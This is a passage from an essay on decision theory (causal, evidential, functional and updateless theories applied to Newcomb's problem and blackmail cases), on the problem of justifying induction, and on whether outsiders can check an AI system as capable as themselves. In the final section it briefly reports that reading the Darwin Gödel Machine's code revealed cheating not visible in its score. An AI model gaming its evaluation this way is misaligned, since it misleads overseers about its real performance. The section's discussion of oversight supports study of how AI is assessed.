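Some respected theories of choice fail even this easy test. According to causal decision theory, an agent should take the action with the best expected effects. The theory's best-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes, so under causal decision theory it should take both.

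Now suppose the agent hears about this a day earlier. Tomorrow a predictor that is right 99% of the time will read the agent's code and fill the boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the expected value of each disposition:

$$\text{one-boxer: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two-boxer: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Today the agent's code is one of the causes of the prediction, so causal decision theory counts the whole difference in expected payoff between one-boxing and two-boxing. The agent should pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. Being a one-boxer is worth more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

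The replacement would, oddly, take one box tomorrow from the first predictor, which reads the code after the rewrite, but both boxes from a second, equally accurate predictor that read the code yesterday. Rewriting the code today can influence only predictors that read it later, so causal decision theory gives no reason to take one box from the second.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the same dependence on timing in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make the agent cooperate, because both copies will then get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, a programmer who can change one agent should make it defect, because the other will not change with it.

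Evidential decision theory, which favors the action that would be the best news, fails a similar test. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the request arrives, the evidential agent pays, because paying would be good news: it would mean there was no scandal. But an agent that pays will get the request whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. Before the researcher acts, evidential decision theory itself favors becoming an agent that refuses.

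Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards people who will choose irrationally. If a tyrant jailed everyone who could add, a citizen would have good reason to forget how, but this wouldn't show that arithmetic was mistaken. The reply is a fair defense of the theory's recommendations about particular acts, but it doesn't help an agent defend itself after the rewrite. When that agent turns down $1,000, it acts irrationally by the standard of causal decision theory. It can only point out that, by the same standard, it was once rational to become the kind of agent that does this.

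*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers another solution. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may not know whether it is the simulation. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, causal decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. But this doesn't help if the predictor can analyze the agent's code without running it.

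*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a different theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. The predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure, so the agent imagines both changing together and takes one box. Two-boxers object that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever is in them. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that this comparison changes the choice but not the prediction, which is like asking what would happen if a working calculator gave the wrong sum while arithmetic stayed the same. Defenders of each theory can claim that its choices are never worse than the alternatives, when the agent imagines those alternatives as the theory prescribes. This is the same problem Lewis raised with the consumer magazines. The paper favors comparing how much utility agents actually get, but two-boxers consider this unfair because the agents face different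 boxes.

### Choosing the policy before the problem

The version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once avoids the conflict between earlier and later choices. If P<sub>0</sub>(w) is the probability the agent first gave to world w, it follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P_0(w)\, U(w, \pi)$$

U(w, π) is the utility in world w of having policy π, including the effects of other agents' predictions about π. The agent later takes the action π assigns to whatever it observes, without recalculating which policy is best. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box, and it has no reason to rewrite itself beforehand.

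An agent that can't list all its policies can still choose rules for a few important kinds of situation. Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case would be a good candidate for such a rule. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory will pay once the virus is out, so he releases it. He would not release it if the agent were known to refuse.

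But the best policy depends on who else might make such a threat. Some blackmailers might be reckless and release the virus whatever they expect the agent to do. An agent that faces three cautious blackmailers and one reckless one loses $400 million if it always pays and $150 million if it always refuses. If one is cautious and three are reckless, the agent still loses $400 million by paying, but it loses $450 million by refusing. Refusing is better as long as there are fewer than two reckless blackmailers for every cautious one. The agent has to estimate this ratio before it meets any of them, and refusing protects it from the cautious ones only if they can predict its policy.

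The main objection is that an updateless agent gives things up for the sake of possibilities it knows are not real. An agent that pays the predictor $10 after the coin lands heads gains nothing by paying. Its defender can only answer that paying was part of the best policy according to the agent's starting beliefs. Many people find this no more convincing than the argument for leaving $1,000 in Newcomb's transparent box.

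An agent with limited resources also starts from almost arbitrary beliefs, which adds to the difficulty. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit replacing heads. If the agent's first guess was 50% for each, a policy of paying is still worth $45. If a poor first guess gave 95% to even, the same policy is worth −$4.50 and the agent should refuse. It could wait and make a better guess, but by then the predictor may have finished reading its code. Whatever the agent decides, if it reasons updatelessly it will approve of the policy that maximizes the formula under its first guess, however poor that guess was.

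An agent that considers whole strategies must also evaluate them from the right point of view. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was correct. If the agent applies causal decision theory to whole strategies after the prediction is made, its preferences can be unstable. Leaning toward one box makes it think the predictor expected one box, so taking both and betting that the prediction was wrong looks better.

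Soares and Fallenstein consider policy selection promising, but an agent that uses it still has to judge options it won't take, as in the five-and-ten problem. Without a reliable way to do this, it can't calculate U(w, π) for the policies it rejects, so it can't fully explain why its own policy is better.

### Using the mind one has

The formula for policies and the defense of induction both start from something the agent hasn't justified. Yudkowsky accepts that all justification does this. In his view, people should not trust their brains blindly, because brains make mistakes, but they have no better tool for finding those mistakes. They should therefore use all of their present reasoning to examine that reasoning, and ask how well it works on different kinds of problems.

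The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* defends a similar position and cites Frank Ramsey's observation that people can test their memory only by relying on it. Someone might memorize 20 words on Monday and test her recall against a written list on Tuesday. The test is circular because she has to remember which list she used and what the test was for. But if she recalls only 12 of the words, she could still learn that her memory for lists is poor.

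Externalists about justification go further and hold that if a rule of reasoning is reliable, someone who uses it on justified premises reaches a justified conclusion, whether or not she can show that the rule is reliable. On this view, an agent with a good policy has already met the standard. The two identical mail sorters, neither of which could explain its program, would be equally justified. Lipton, who is sympathetic to this approach, warns that reliability alone is too weak a standard. Someone who believed an accurate thermometer's record without ever checking it would meet it.

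A skeptic can reply to Yudkowsky that the counter-inductivist also examines his present reasoning by using it, and approves of it. The skeptic can reply to the externalist that "if the rule is reliable, the belief is justified" leaves open whether the rule is reliable, which was the original question. According to the skeptic, an agent that tries to settle this question will either give reasons for its reasons without end, argue in a circle, or stop at something it simply asserts.

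Defenders of circular arguments mostly concede that such arguments can't persuade this skeptic, but they point out that deduction has the same problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts both "p" and "if p, then q" but won't infer q. When Achilles adds the rule as another premise, the tortoise accepts that too, but still won't infer q. Nobody can argue a person into using a rule if he refuses to use any. The philosopher David Papineau therefore describes the inductive defense of induction as "not supposed to do very much". It checks that our beliefs are consistent with one another.

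The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that a way of reasoning is acceptable until shown to be faulty, and that counter-induction is faulty because its predictions usually fail. Those failures give people who already learn from experience a good reason to reject counter-induction, but a counter-inductivist would count them as evidence in its favor.

As the skeptic says, none of this gives an agent a defense free of unexamined assumptions. No policy could have such a defense, so the skeptic's argument gives the agent no reason to prefer another one. Yudkowsky's advice is more useful, because an agent that follows it may find and correct particular faults. Externalism describes what it is for the agent to reason well, but it doesn't help answer nostalgebraist's question of what the agent itself could establish.

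### What outsiders can check

Nostalgebraist's parity claim was that an AI system at least as capable as people can assess itself in any way that they can assess it, so people also fail wherever it fails. The second half follows from the first, so the claim depends on whether the first half is true.

One problem is that outsiders may have more time to check the agent's choices than the agent does. The agent in the earlier example built up about 3.6 million unchecked choices in an hour. If it stopped, a thousand people each checking one choice a second could clear that backlog in about an hour. A thousand copies of the agent could not match them if each copy kept making 1,000 fast choices a second while it checked, because the copies would add 3.6 billion unchecked choices in that hour. An agent can therefore be as capable as each of its assessors and still be unable to clear a backlog that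 they can clear together.

Outsiders may also have evidence that the agent lacks. If an agent's only thermometer reads five degrees too high, every temperature it records will have the same error, but someone with a second thermometer can detect this immediately. Reading the Darwin Gödel Machine's code likewise revealed cheating that was not visible in its score.

A third advantage outsiders have is that they can rerun the agent. If a meal of berries has a 1% chance of killing the agent, the agent can't safely learn this by experiment. Outsiders with an accurate simulation could run the meal 1,000 times and expect about ten deaths, with less than one chance in 20,000 of seeing none. They could also predict the agent's next choice, as long as they didn't tell the agent the prediction. The agent could simulate an earlier version of itself, but that version wouldn't know the results of the simulation.

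Proof is another exception. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving its own system sound, but people who accept stronger axioms can prove it.

Nostalgebraist could reply that these advantages come from the assessors' situation, not their intelligence. An equally capable agent with the same time, instruments and simulations could assess another copy of itself in the same way. This is true and rescues a version of the claim, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because an agent's failure to assess itself while it is acting no longer shows that outsiders will fail too.

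The claim is stronger for general theories of good decisions. If people had a theory that could justify the overall policy of any agent as capable as themselves, and could apply it with their own resources, an equally capable agent could learn it and apply it to itself. So if no such agent can justify itself by a theory, people probably don't have a usable one either. Nostalgebraist drew a similar conclusion when a commenter recommended Yudkowsky's approach. He wrote that if an agent can at most manage the regress as well as it can, people may be unable to make theoretically grounded comparisons of agents as strong as themselves. The commenter thought people could still compare such agents if they were willing to make assumptions about the world.

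Testing from outside does depend on such assumptions, and it works best when the assessors don't share the agent's faults. Lipton describes three identical computers on the Apollo spacecraft that did the same calculations at the same time. If one gave a different result, the system used the result from the other two. If each computer had an independent 1% chance of error, at least two would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But a mistake in the program they shared would make all three give the same wrong answer.
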